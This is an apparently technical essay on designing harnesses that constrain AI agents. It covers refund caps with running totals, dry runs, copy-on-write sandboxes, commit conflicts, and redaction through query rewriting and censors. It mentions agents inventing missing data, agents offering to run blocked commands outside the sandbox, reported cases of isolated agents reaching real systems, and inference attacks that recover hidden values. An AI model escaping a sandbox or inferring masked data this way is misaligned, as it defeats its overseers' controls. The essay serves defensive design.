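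Payment companies pass this information on to merchants' software in different ways. Adyen's *Partial authorizations* describes a separate result, `PartiallyAuthorised`, which comes with the authorised amount. In an example from Stripe's *Partial authorization*, a merchant requests $100 and the issuer approves $70. If the merchant has chosen automatic capture, which takes the money as soon as the issuer approves it, the main part of the response shows an amount of $70 and the status "succeeded". The original $100 appears only in the details of the charge, which the merchant's software has to request explicitly. A harness that read only the main part would report a successful payment and miss the $30 shortfall.

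Stripe recommends manual capture, which lets the merchant review the approved amount before taking it. The shop could handle unclear refund cases in a similar way, with the harness calculating the smaller amount and a person confirming it before any money moves.

### How a capped refund pays out in full

Suppose the harness caps each refund call at $500 and returns only "success". The shop owes $1,200 to customer 4417. A careful agent requests the full amount, and the harness pays $500. The agent checks the ledger, finds $700 outstanding and requests that amount. The harness pays another $500. The agent checks again and requests the last $200, which the harness pays in full.

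| Requested call | Paid with a $500 cap per call | Paid with a $500 running daily total |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $1,200 | $500 | $500 |
| Refund $700 | $500 | Refused |
| Refund $200 | $200 | Refused, if the agent asks again |
| **Total** | **$1,200** | **$500** |

If the shop owes D and the cap is c, the agent needs ⌈D/c⌉ calls (D divided by c, rounded up) to pay everything, so it needs three here. The cap slows the payment but doesn't reduce the total, and the agent unintentionally defeats it just by checking its work.

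The running total r from the refund automaton prevents this, because the first payment uses up the day's limit. The harness should then return a refusal, since a "successful" refund of $0 would encourage the agent to try again. Card payments follow the same convention. Valitor's *Partial auth* requires merchants to treat a partial approval of zero as a decline.

The total has to cover all of the shop's agents and conversations, or it would restart at zero with each new conversation. The harness also has to reserve the money before it pays. Otherwise two simultaneous calls could both read r = 0 and pay $500 each. If a payment fails, the harness releases the reservation.

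A daily total still lets the agent pay $500 today, $500 tomorrow and $200 the day after. The shop's rule permits this, but the customer receives the full amount without review. The customer could also be overpaid. If the agent pays another $500 tomorrow and a reviewer then approves the $700 held over from today, the customer will have received $1,700. To prevent this, the harness should refuse further refunds on the same order while the remainder awaits review.

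*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for keeping track across calls. It tested a monitor for agents' plans on synthetic cases. When the monitor checked one turn at a time, its F1 score was only 0.500 on harmful plans spread over several steps, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A version that also tracked costs, permissions and other history across turns did better on 120 sessions that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers have not tested it on real sessions, and the monitor doesn't substitute calls, so this supports the running total only in a general way.

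### Which numbers the harness can reduce

A $1,200 refund is easy to reduce to $500 because the customer can use the partial amount and the shop can pay the rest later. But if an agent pays only $500 of a tenant's $1,200 rent, the tenant is still in arrears and may owe a late fee. If it sends $500 for a $1,200 machine, it doesn't get the machine and has to recover the money. The harness should refuse such payments or ask a person to approve the full amount.

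Within one transaction, Visa allows partial approval of the purchase but not of cash back, the money a customer withdraws at the till. Partial approval suits fuel particularly well because a pump can shut off at exactly the approved amount. It may not work for very small amounts. Stripe, for example, declines a partly authorised payment that falls below its minimum charge.

A smaller number isn't always safer. Reducing how long a system keeps backups from 90 days to 30 deletes more data. Some numeric arguments are identifiers, so reducing customer number 4417 to 500 would send the refund to a different customer. A designer therefore has to mark each argument the harness may change and specify its unit and which direction is safer.

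Page sizes, the number of results one call may return, are usually easy to reduce. Google recommends that an API quietly lower an excessive page size to its maximum. The API's responses include a token for fetching the next page, so the caller can tell that more results remain. Twilio instead rejects any page size over 1,000 with an error that states the maximum, as documented in *20007*. OpenBao's *Safely limit pagination via ACL policies* describes an access policy that silently adds the maximum limit to a request that has none. If an agent counting the shop's orders receives the first 1,000 with no sign that there are more, it may report that the shop has 1,000 orders.

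If the model sets too long a time limit for a shell command, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lowers it to the maximum instead of rejecting the call, according to its *Hooks reference*. The maximum is normally ten minutes, so if the model requests 30 minutes for a long build, Claude Code waits for ten. This is usually harmless because, according to the *Tools reference*, a command that reaches its limit normally moves to the background and keeps running. The result shows the model that the command hasn't finished, how long the limit was and where to find the output.

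The exceptions, which Claude Code stops at the limit, are commands that start with `sleep` or run the version-control program `git`, and compound commands that it can't fully parse. A `git` download that needed 20 minutes would therefore fail after ten, even if the model had allowed 30.

ConnectOnion, a framework for building agents, now passes the caller's time limit through unchanged. ConnectOnion's *Ten minutes was not a timeout policy* (2026) presents the change as a way to make the tool enforce the limit given in its timeout argument, and describes a test with a limit of 7,200 seconds. If a command times out, the framework records an error that the model can read. However, a stuck command can now hold up the agent for two hours if the model sets a limit that long.

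## Dry runs and sandboxed execution

The shop's clean-up script would delete 30 duplicates from an orders table of 1,240 rows. The harness can substitute a dry run, which predicts the deletion, or run the script in a sandbox, where it deletes the 30 rows from a copy. Either way, the live table keeps all 1,240 rows. After a sandboxed run, however, the copy and the live table differ, and the harness has to direct each later call to one or the other.

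### How much a dry run checks

The simplest dry run only reads the script. It can catch a missing bracket, but it can't count duplicates without contacting the database. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a dry run that does little more. According to *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, the option `--dry-run=client` prints the object that the command-line tool would send to the server, without sending it.

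A better dry run compares the request with the real system. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud infrastructure through configuration files, does this. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, it reads the infrastructure's current state, compares it with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. The shop's harness could do something similar by turning the script's `DELETE` into a `SELECT` with the same conditions, which would return the 30 rows.

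That list may still include an order that the database wouldn't let the agent delete. If an invoice refers to one of the 30 orders, a foreign key can block the deletion, but a `SELECT` doesn't trigger that check. To find such problems, the server has to do everything except save the result. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a dry run that does this. The server fills in default values, validates the object, and passes it through admission controllers, which are components that can reject or modify a request. It then returns the final object without storing it.

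In many databases, the harness can get a similar result with a transaction that it cancels at the end:

`BEGIN; DELETE ...; ROLLBACK;`

The database checks the foreign keys, reports 30 deleted rows and then restores them. But if the script contains its own `COMMIT`, the deletion becomes permanent before the harness reaches `ROLLBACK`. The harness should refuse to dry-run such a script, or run it on a copy.

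A more thorough dry run also involves more components, and any of them might have real side effects. For example, one of Kubernetes' admission controllers adjusts the available quota when a request arrives, so its developers had to make it recognise dry runs. Admission controllers can also be outside services, whose behaviour Kubernetes can't check, so the 2018 design required the operator to declare that such a service supported dry runs. If a dry run would call a service without this declaration, Kubernetes rejects the entire request.

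The shop's harness should be equally strict, using dry runs only for functions that a developer has tested. Many APIs ignore arguments they don't recognise, so adding `dry_run=true` to an untested call may execute the call for real.

### A successful preview can look like a successful action

Kubernetes is designed to make the response to a dry run as close as possible to the real one. This helps a person who asked for a dry run, but it can mislead an agent that didn't. The response has the normal success code, and the returned object includes a creation time. The main clues that the object doesn't exist are that its unique identifier and any automatically generated name are empty. If the harness adds the dry-run parameter itself and returns the response unchanged, the agent will probably conclude that it created the object.

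If the agent then tries to update the object and the harness also turns this call into a dry run, Kubernetes returns a "NotFound" error because it never stored the object. The agent may try to create it again, receive another success code and get the same error on the next update. Each dry run starts from the real system's state, so a series of dry runs can't preview a job whose later steps build on earlier ones.

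A harness can also mistake a successful preview for a failure. With Terraform's option for detailed exit codes, 0 means the plan succeeded with no changes, 1 means an error, and 2 means the plan succeeded and contains changes. Command-line programs usually return 0 for success, so a harness that treats every other code as an error would report any plan containing changes as a failure.

### What a dry run cannot foresee

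Suppose the harness previews the clean-up on Monday, and a reviewer approves it on Tuesday. If two more duplicates arrive overnight, the script will delete 32 rows, including two that nobody reviewed. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan.

Terraform can also save a plan to a file. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying a saved plan makes only the changes listed in it. The shop could similarly save the identifiers of the 30 rows and delete only those. Before deleting them, it would have to check that the rows haven't changed, because a customer may have paid for one of the "duplicates" overnight. If the saved plan might include secrets, the harness should keep it from the agent. Terraform's plan files store sensitive values in plain text, even when the terminal hides them.

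Some values don't exist until the real action happens. phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command* notes that Terraform prints "(known after apply)" for details such as a new server's IP address. If the agent's next call needs that address, the agent has to wait, or it might invent one, as the agents in *The Verifier Tax* did with customer details.

A dry run also can't predict how an outside service will respond. If the clean-up script asks a payment provider to cancel the charges for the duplicate orders, nothing in the shop's database shows whether the provider will accept the request. The preview should list those requests as untested.

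### One-way isolation

A sandbox avoids some of this guesswork by running the script. Copying the whole system to make a sandbox can be slow, and the copy may differ from the original in ways that affect the result. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that avoids the full copy, designed for people trying out untrusted software. The program can read the real system, but its writes go to a private area that other programs don't use.

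The method relies on copy-on-write, which copies a file only when the program first changes it. Suppose a sandboxed program edits `orders.csv`:

1. The program reads `orders.csv` and receives the contents of the real file.
2. The program deletes a line. The sandbox copies the file to private storage and changes the copy.
3. The program reads `orders.csv` again and receives the changed copy.
4. A program outside the sandbox reads `orders.csv` and receives the original.

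Directories need the same treatment, because creating a file also changes the list of files in its directory. The sandbox copies the list but leaves its other entries pointing to the real files.

The third step makes this a usable environment. *Isolated Program Execution*, by Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, describes an earlier system from the same research group that also adjusted later reads to include the redirected writes. A sandbox could instead suppress the write and return a success code, but Sun and colleagues treat suppression as a last resort because most programs rely on being able to read back what they have written.

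Their system typically slowed programs by less than 10%. However, they designed it to protect data from changes, and it does little to keep data secret. A sandboxed script could still read the shop's card numbers, so the harness needs a separate control to enforce the rule about exporting them.

### Sandboxes for agents

Recent systems apply the same idea to agents. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that gives each coding agent its own copy-on-write workspace. The agent can edit and delete files there without asking, but needs approval to commit the changes to the real files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself. A substituting harness needs this restriction too, just as it has to block early purges of soft-deleted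 records.

Not every sandbox with an undo function meets this requirement. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) defines the state after a command C as

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Δ_C if C succeeds, and Sₜ if C fails,

where Sₜ is the state before the command and Δ_C is the change it makes. This prevents a crash from leaving half-finished work. But if the clean-up script successfully deletes the wrong 30 rows, the formula keeps the deletion. The harness also has to hold the results of successful commands until somebody reviews them.

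Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents can spot unwanted changes themselves. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, which listed the changed files after each command, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal. One deployment script, for example, copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes, so a user could have rejected them.

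This is encouraging, but the projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. An unexpected deletion that is easy to notice in such a small project could get lost among hundreds of legitimate changes in a large one. The shop's reviewer should therefore see not only the total but also the 30 deleted orders next to the orders they duplicate.

Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as a build that needs files from elsewhere on the machine. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 41 of them the sandbox was too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm. When a command fails in the sandbox, some coding agents offer to run it outside. A harness that substitutes a sandboxed run for a forbidden call must turn this option off, because running the command outside the sandbox is the forbidden call.

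### Two versions of the orders table

Suppose the harness runs the clean-up script on a copy of the database. The script reports 30 deleted rows. The copy now has 1,210 rows, and the live table still has 1,240. The agent then counts the orders to check the clean-up, creates an invoice for each order, and compares the number of invoices with the number of orders.

| Agent's step | All calls use the copy | All calls use the live system | Database queries use the copy, invoicing uses the live system |
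|---|---|---|---|
| Count the orders | 1,210 | 1,240 | 1,210 |
| Create the invoices | 1,210, all in the copy | 1,240 real invoices | 1,240 real invoices |
| Compare invoices with orders | 1,210 and 1,210 | 1,240 and 1,240 | 1,240 and 1,210 |

If every call uses the copy, the agent's results are consistent and no customer receives an invoice. A reviewer can later commit the deletions and invoices together, or discard both. The agent still has to be told that none of this has happened in the live system, or it may tell the user that the invoices are ready.

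If the three later calls use the live system, the first count shows that the table still has 1,240 rows after the script supposedly deleted 30. The agent may decide that the script failed and look for another way to delete the rows. If it misses the discrepancy and continues, it creates 30 unwanted invoices, and the final comparison doesn't detect the error. Using the live system is safe only if the agent knows that the script ran on a copy and the agent doesn't create the invoices, in which case the sandbox has served as an elaborate dry run.

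The mixture in the last column can easily happen by accident. The harness may have a copy of the database but no copy of the billing service, which reads the live table. The agent's count shows that the clean-up worked, so it has good reason to create the invoices. It discovers the mismatch only afterwards, and it will probably blame the billing service because its evidence shows that the shop has 1,210 orders.

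Let L be the live state and s(L) the state after the script runs. The agent creates the invoices because the script has removed the duplicates, so that call has to start from s(L). If i is the effect of creating the invoices, the result is i(s(L)), and the final comparison has to read both numbers from that state. Reading both from i(L) would hide the duplicates, and reading one from each state produces the mismatch.

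**Once the harness redirects a write to a copy, every later call that depends on that write, directly or through other calls, must use the same copy. If a call can't use the copy, the harness must hold or refuse it.**

Sun and colleagues give a narrower version of this rule, which requires later reads of a redirected resource to go where the write went. Agents need the broader version because they can carry information from one resource to another, as this one does from orders to invoices.

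The harness can't always detect which calls depend on the script. The agent might read the number 1,210 and mention it in an email an hour later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records how each tool result feeds into later calls, including through summaries. A simpler approach is to treat every later call in the job as dependent until somebody commits or discards the copy. This delays some unrelated work, but the harness doesn't have to infer what influenced the model.

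Copy-on-write can also mix old and new data, though less severely, because the program still reads unchanged data from the live system. If the sandbox has copied the orders table but reads payments live, the agent may find a payment for an order that is missing from its copy. A snapshot of the whole database at one moment avoids this, but it gets more out of date the longer the agent works.

### Committing and discarding changes

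To discard a sandbox, the harness deletes the private copy and notifies the agent that its earlier results no longer apply. Undoing changes in the real folder is less reliable. Chen and colleagues simulated failed agent steps and compared Cordon's rollback with commands from Git. Two of the Git methods left a median of 73 differences, and the job could not resume in any of 15 trials. A third method also removed untracked files, and 12 of 15 trials resumed, but it didn't restore changed file permissions. All 15 resumed with Cordon.

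Committing the sandbox's changes is harder because the live system may have changed since the copy was made. Suppose orders 881 and 882 are duplicates. At 10:00 the sandboxed script reads both, keeps 881 and deletes 882 from the copy. At 10:20 an employee notices the duplicates in the live table and deletes 881. At 11:00 a reviewer commits the sandbox's changes, which deletes 882 from the live table. The customer now has no order, although each deletion was sensible by itself.

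A check for rows that both sides changed would miss this conflict, because the script changed only 882 and the employee changed only 881. The check also has to consider what the script read. Sun and colleagues formalise this by treating all actions inside the sandbox as one transaction, Tᵢ, and all actions outside it during the same period as another, Tₕ. RS(T) is the set of objects that a transaction reads, and WS(T) is the set it writes. Their strictest test, noninterference, requires that

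RS(Tᵢ) ∩ WS(Tₕ) = ∅, RS(Tₕ) ∩ WS(Tᵢ) = ∅ and WS(Tᵢ) ∩ WS(Tₕ) = ∅.

Order 881 is in both RS(Tᵢ) and WS(Tₕ), so this test detects the conflict. But it would also block the commit if the employee had changed the order before the script read it, even though the script would then have seen the current version.

Databases commonly use a looser test, serializability, which accepts any result that could have come from running one transaction entirely before the other. Sun and colleagues reject it because a user could approve a file in the sandbox and then find it missing after the commit. This could happen if someone outside the sandbox had deleted the file, since the test could accept an order in which the deletion came last.

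They instead require the result to be the same as if everything in the sandbox had happened at the moment of the commit. This holds if the sandbox first read each object after the last outside change to it. The script read 881 at 10:00 and the employee changed it at 10:20, so the sandbox can't commit automatically. The user can then discard the work, rerun the script in a new sandbox, or resolve the conflict by hand. Rerunning the script is a good choice for the shop, because it will find that 882 no longer has a duplicate.

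The size of the objects being checked also matters. If the check treats the orders table as one object, a single new order will block the commit, and a busy shop might never be able to commit. Sun and colleagues had a similar problem with log files, which many programs add to, and solved it by comparing the contents in more detail. The shop can instead check just the 30 deleted rows and the rows they duplicate. A change elsewhere in the table might create a new duplicate, but it wouldn't make any of the 30 deletions wrong.

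Agent sandboxes handle conflicts differently. *Aegis OS* uses a three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. This works well when two people edit unrelated parts of a document, but it could miss a conflict like the one between orders 881 and 882, where the changes don't overlap. YoloFS leaves conflicts between sessions to other systems.

### Emails, payments and other outside effects

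*DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox with fast rollback, but the rollback restores only the state inside the sandbox, so it can't undo a sent email. For changes to remote systems, *DeltaBox* suggests transactions run by the remote service, delayed outputs, or compensating actions, such as a refund that reverses a payment.

Cordon delays outputs by putting them in an "outbox". In the shop, the emails for the 1,210 invoices would wait there while the invoices stayed in the copy. The harness applies the database changes and sends the emails if the reviewer commits the job, and deletes both if the reviewer discards it. Each message has an idempotency key, an identifier used to recognise repeats, so that a crash during sending doesn't cause it to be sent twice.

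This suits emails because the agent can usually continue without a reply. Payments are harder. Sun and colleagues require any component that holds back a write to answer later reads as if the write had happened, but the harness can't determine whether a bank would approve a payment it hasn't received. It can only return "pending" and hold every call that depends on the bank's answer. Compensating actions may not help either, because a refund is hard to reverse.

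Chen and colleagues report that Cordon stopped all 45 risky jobs in their test before they caused harm, while simulated versions of existing defences stopped 14. They built the jobs around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the gap would probably be smaller on other jobs. On samples from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, which suggests that agents can still do ordinary work when their effects are held back.

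Cordon's guarantees cover only the operations that pass through it. A copy of the shop's database might contain a working key for the email service, and a sandboxed script that finds the key could send real messages if it has network access. The harness should replace such keys with dummy ones and block network access by default, as Cordon does for commands. In incidents disclosed in 2026, supposedly isolated agents had reached real systems, so designers must verify isolation. For the shop, they should try to reach the live database, the billing service and an outside address from inside the sandbox, and repeat the test whenever somebody changes its configuration.

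## Redacted inputs, queries and outputs

A sandbox stops an agent from changing the shop's live data, but the agent can still read card numbers and repeat them in an email. Redaction removes or masks the protected part of a call and lets the rest go ahead. An agent acts on what it reads and may not notice that something is missing, so redaction may not be the mildest kind of substitution, even though it usually changes nothing in the live system.

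### Three places to redact

Suppose an agent is investigating customer 4417's complaint about a double charge. The harness can redact the arguments of the agent's calls, the queries sent to the database, or the results that come back.

Masking arguments controls what the agent sends out. If the agent writes an email to a courier that includes the customer's card number, the harness can replace the digits with asterisks. This works well when a person reads the argument, since they can see from the asterisks that something is missing, but badly when another program uses it. If the harness masks the address in `find_orders(email="ana@example.com")`, the search finds nothing, and the agent may conclude that the customer has never ordered anything.

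By the time the harness checks an outgoing message, the model has already read the card number and may write it in a form the check doesn't recognise. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested a filter for documents that agents draft for publication. The filter rejected a secret value in all five positions they tried, even with altered capitals or spacing, but missed it in two of them when they replaced the spaces with hyphens.

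Rewriting the query avoids this problem because the model never receives the number. The agent might request

`SELECT id, total, card_number FROM orders WHERE customer = 4417;`

and the harness would run

`SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = 4417;`

The shop's rule on exports requires this method. However, many tools don't accept queries. They take a record number and return the whole record.

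With those tools, the harness can let the call run and mask the result before the model reads it. The protected values then pass through the harness, so the designer also has to keep them out of its logs. But this is the only point where the harness can remove something it couldn't have predicted, such as an instruction an attacker hid in an order note.

### Adding a condition to the query

Database researchers have studied rewritten queries for half a century. *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) described the method for INGRES, an early relational database. The system changes each query into one that can't break the access rules, then runs it without further checks.

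Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, gives an example in which Smith may see only his own employee record. If he asks for Jones's salary, the system adds his restriction to the query. In modern SQL, the result would be:

`SELECT salary FROM employee WHERE name = 'Jones' AND name = 'Smith';`

No record has both names, so Smith gets an empty result. He would get the same result if the company had no employee called Jones.

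Oracle's Virtual Private Database works in a similar way. When a query reaches a protected table, the server calls a function that returns a condition, then adds that condition to the query. The shop could use this to restrict the agent to the orders of the customer it is serving, however the agent words its query.

### Alice's grade and the average order

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, named this approach the Truman model. The name recalls The Truman Show, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. If D is the whole database and Dᵤ is the part that user u may see, the system replaces the query Q with a safe query Qₛ such that

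Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ).

The user gets a correct answer about Dᵤ but may take it for an answer about D. In *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues credit this objection to Rizvi and colleagues and illustrate it with a student, Alice, who may see only her own grades. When she asks for the highest grade in Databases 101, the system returns her own highest grade in the course, and she may think she is the best in the class.

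An agent can make the same mistake and then act on it. Suppose customer 4417 has placed four orders, for $100, $100, $100 and $900. A rule hides the last one from the agent because the shop's fraud team is investigating it. An employee asks the agent for the customer's average order. The true average is

(100 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 4 = $300.

If the harness hides the last order without notice, the agent gets

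(100 + 100 + 100) / 3 = $100.

If the shop gives free delivery to customers who average over $200, the agent will wrongly deny it to this one.

Returning the true average isn't safe either. The agent can see three orders that total $300. If it learns that there are four orders with an average of $300, it can calculate the hidden order's amount as 4 × 300 − 300 = $900.

Byun describes a similar trick with salaries. Someone who wants Smith's salary asks for the number of employees whose names are at or after "Smith" in the alphabet (n), their average salary (a), and the average salary of those strictly after Smith (b). Smith's salary is then na − (n − 1)b. A rule that allows averages only over large groups doesn't prevent this, because both groups can be large.

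Another rule in Byun's slides allows any average over a whole table but restricts averages over part of it. Byun considers this rule safe, but it fails in the shop's example if the table contains only these four orders, because the agent can see every row except one. The rule also gives inconsistent results. An employee who may see only the toy department's records gets the whole company's average salary from a plain query. If he adds the condition that names come after "AAAAA", which excludes nobody, he gets the toy department's average instead. An agent that reworded its query to check the result would get two different averages with no explanation.

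| Harness's response | What the agent receives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original query | $300 | The agent may be able to calculate the hidden order |
| Hide the order silently | $100 | The answer is wrong |
| Hide the order and disclose the restriction | $100, based only on orders the agent may see | The true average remains unknown |
| Refuse | An explanation that the agent may not calculate this average | The agent has to find another way to help |

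Disclosing the restriction is usually best for the shop. The harness should attach the same notice to every answer from this table, even when it has left nothing out. Otherwise the notice would reveal that customer 4417 has a hidden order.

Rizvi and colleagues preferred refusal, so in their non-Truman model the system runs valid queries unchanged and rejects all others. As Byun explains, a query is valid if an equivalent one exists that uses only data the user may see. Alice can therefore query her own average but not the class average. Validity can also depend on the current data. For example, if students may see a course's average grade only when more than ten students are enrolled, a query for that average becomes invalid when enrollment falls to ten.

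This model never gives a misleading answer, but it is hard to implement in full. Kanza and colleagues note that the general validity test can be undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer it correctly. A practical checker must therefore reject some harmless queries. An agent can often recover from a rejection by asking for the average of the visible orders, and its history then contains the query that actually ran.

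### When a restricted answer is correct

Wang, Yu and colleagues proposed three criteria for restricted answers in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (2007). Let S(D, Q) be the ordinary answer to query Q on database D, and A(D, P, Q) the restricted answer under policy P. Each cell of the restricted answer contains either a value or the mark "unauthorized". The notation R₁ ⊑ R₂ means that every row of R₁ matches a row of R₂, ignoring cells that are marked "unauthorized" in R₁.

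Answer correctness, which Wang and colleagues call soundness, requires that

A(D, P, Q) ⊑ S(D, Q)

for every database, policy and query. The restricted answer may omit information, but it may not contain anything false.

Their second criterion is security. Two databases are equivalent under the policy, written D ≡ₚ D′, if they contain the same permitted information. Equivalent databases must produce the same restricted answer:

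if D ≡ₚ D′, then A(D, P, Q) = A(D′, P, Q).

An answer that meets this criterion can't depend on the hidden data. But a system that always returned an empty table would satisfy both criteria, so Wang and colleagues added a third, "maximum", which requires the answer to contain at least as much as any other answer that would be correct for every database equivalent to D. They treat the first two criteria as essential and the third as a goal, since it may be hard to achieve in practice.

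Under these criteria, the shop can't return any number as the customer's average. Suppose the hidden order could be for $900 or $500. The agent isn't allowed to learn which, so security requires the same answer in both cases. The true average is $300 in the first case and $200 in the second, so no single number is correct in both. The best permitted answer is a cell marked "unauthorized". An average of $100 "from visible orders" is acceptable only because it answers a different question and is labeled that way.

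Masking can even add false rows to a result. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a query takes the list of all customers and subtracts those aged 25 or over. It should return only Jack, who is 21. Nick is 34, but the policy hides his age, so the system doesn't subtract him and returns him too. If the shop's agent used this query to find customers for a youth discount, it would offer one to Nick.

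The system in this example replaces hidden values with NULL, the database's marker for a missing value. Wang and colleagues found that this method can give false results with the SQL operations `MINUS`, `NOT EXISTS` and `NOT IN`, which all depend on something being absent. Averages, totals, counts and maximums also go wrong when rows are missing. A plain list of orders is safer, because each row in a shortened list is still true. But if the agent receives three orders and averages them itself, it will again get $100, so the harness has to disclose the restriction on lists too.

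Masking every value with the same marker also removes useful links between records. If the harness replaces all card numbers with NULL, the agent can't tell whether two orders used the same card. The harness could instead replace each number with a consistent label, such as "card A", in both the orders and the payments. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies (Extended Version)* (Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar method to hide a person in a social network, replacing the name with an anonymous constant while preserving the links between people. For the complaint about a double charge, the agent needs to know only that both charges went to card A. The labels reveal which orders share a card, so the shop should use them only if its rules allow that.

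### Several queries and error messages

An agent can ask hundreds of questions and compare the answers. Wang and colleagues proved that if every individual answer meets their security criterion, no combination of answers can reveal hidden data. This follows because when two equivalent databases give the same answer to each query, any calculation based on those answers must also give the same result for both.

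This protects only what the policy hides. Kanza and colleagues describe a university that wants to conceal which students take which courses, but allows access to one list of each student's grades and another of the grades given in each course. If only one student received a 78, anyone with both lists can work out which course that student took. Whoever writes the policy has to consider such combinations in advance.

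The proof also doesn't cover agents that change the database between queries. In *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin describe an attacker who can add rows to a table but can't read it. To find out whether Bob is in the table, the attacker tries to add a row with Bob's identifier. If the database returns a duplicate error, Bob is already there. They tried this attack and a related one on six widely used database systems, and none prevented either. A soft-deleted account can leak in the same way when an agent tries to reuse its email address. A harness that masks results therefore has to check error messages as well.

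### Refusing and lying

A refusal can also reveal what it is supposed to hide. Researchers study this problem under the name controlled query evaluation. Before the user receives an answer, a component called a censor checks it against the secrets it must protect and what the user could infer from earlier answers. If the true answer would reveal a secret, the censor can refuse or lie. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) analyses both responses, and combinations of them, in a single framework.

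Suppose the shop wants to keep fraud investigations secret but doesn't mind revealing that a customer isn't under investigation. The simplest censor refuses to answer only when the customer is under investigation. An agent that knows this rule can treat each refusal as a "yes". Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, solve this by adding refusals in cases where the true answer would have been harmless. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (2005), they set out the options in decision tables. For the shop, these would give:

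| Database record | Simple refusal | Safe refusal | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | Refuse | Refuse | "Not recorded" |
| Not under investigation | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Not recorded | "Not recorded" | Refuse | "Not recorded" |

With safe refusal, a refusal could mean that the customer is under investigation or that the database has no information. But if the agent knows that every customer has a recorded status, it can rule out the second possibility. A censor that never lies can then keep the secret only by refusing every question about a customer's status, even for customers who aren't under investigation, which makes the system less useful.

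Lying avoids these extra refusals, but every later answer has to be consistent with the lie. If the censor denies that customer 4417 is under investigation, it can't later confirm that the fraud team has frozen the customer's payments. The censor therefore needs a log of what it has told the user.

Sometimes a true answer and a lie are both unsafe. Suppose the shop keeps fraud flags and debt flags secret, and every customer record has a yes or no for each. The agent asks whether customer 4417 has at least one of the two flags, and the censor truthfully answers "yes". The agent then asks about the fraud flag. A "yes" would make the agent believe that the customer has a fraud flag, and a "no" would let it infer a debt flag. Biskup and Weibert call this a "hopeless situation". A censor whose only way to protect secrets is lying has to prevent it by giving a false answer to the first question.

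A censor that can both lie and refuse doesn't have this problem. It can answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second. It must refuse whether or not the customer has a fraud flag, so that the refusal reveals nothing. The agent gets one more true answer than it would from a censor that only lies, and fewer refusals than from one that only refuses.

A more recent version, in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025), answers honestly for as long as possible before it starts to deceive by leaving out true answers. This property is called the "longest honeymoon". The answers a user gets therefore depend on the order of the questions, because an early answer may make a later one dangerous to reveal. Bonatti and colleagues suggest treating several users as one user who asks all their questions. Similarly, the shop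 would need a single log for all its agents, for the same reason it needs a single running total for refunds.

The method is efficient for yes-or-no questions under the paper's restrictions, but answering questions that return lists is computationally hard in general. Most of an agent's database queries return lists, so the shop couldn't easily apply the method to every query.

Lying to most agents is a poor choice, even where it is feasible. Biskup and Weibert argue that refusal at least leaves users with reliable information, which doctors and nurses need to choose the right medication. An agent needs it too, because if a censor falsely answers that a customer isn't under investigation, the agent may approve a refund that the fraud team wanted to stop. Hiding a redaction may make sense if an attacker controls the agent, but otherwise the harness should refuse, consistently enough that the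 refusal reveals nothing.

### Masking results before the model reads them

Lee and Lee also tested redaction with language models, using certificates of origin, which are trade documents that list goods and the names of the exporter, producer and recipient. Of the fields tested, only the names were protected. Lee and Lee compared three methods: instructing the model to keep the names private, controlling which tools the model could see, and masking the names in a tool's result before it reached the model.

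Lee and Lee first checked the results without running any models. In 105 cases with protected names in known fields, the names appeared in all 105 results under each of the first two methods and in none under masking. Masking left the permitted fields intact and took about 19 millionths of a second. This outcome is unsurprising, since the software deletes named fields by design, and they acknowledge that they built the system to pass such cases.

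The tests with nine model configurations are more informative about the cost of masking:

| | Instructions only | Masked results |
|---|---|---|
| Protected names reached the model | 439 of 439 runs | 0 of 439 runs |
| Model revealed a name under adversarial requests | 56 of 219 runs | 0 of 219 runs |
| Model completed an ordinary request | 219 of 220 runs | 219 of 220 runs |

One small open model, Qwen3 8B, produced 47 of the 56 leaks, and three configurations produced none. Testing only one of those three would not show that instructions are enough, because the names still reached the model in every run and an agent could pass them on in a later call.

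The equal success rates show that masking did no harm on ordinary requests, but those requests didn't require the protected names, so the results don't show what happens when a task depends on masked information. The test software also fetched each certificate itself and put it in the prompt, so the models didn't have to plan a series of calls based on incomplete results. The experiment therefore can't show how often an agent would make a mistake like the $100 average.

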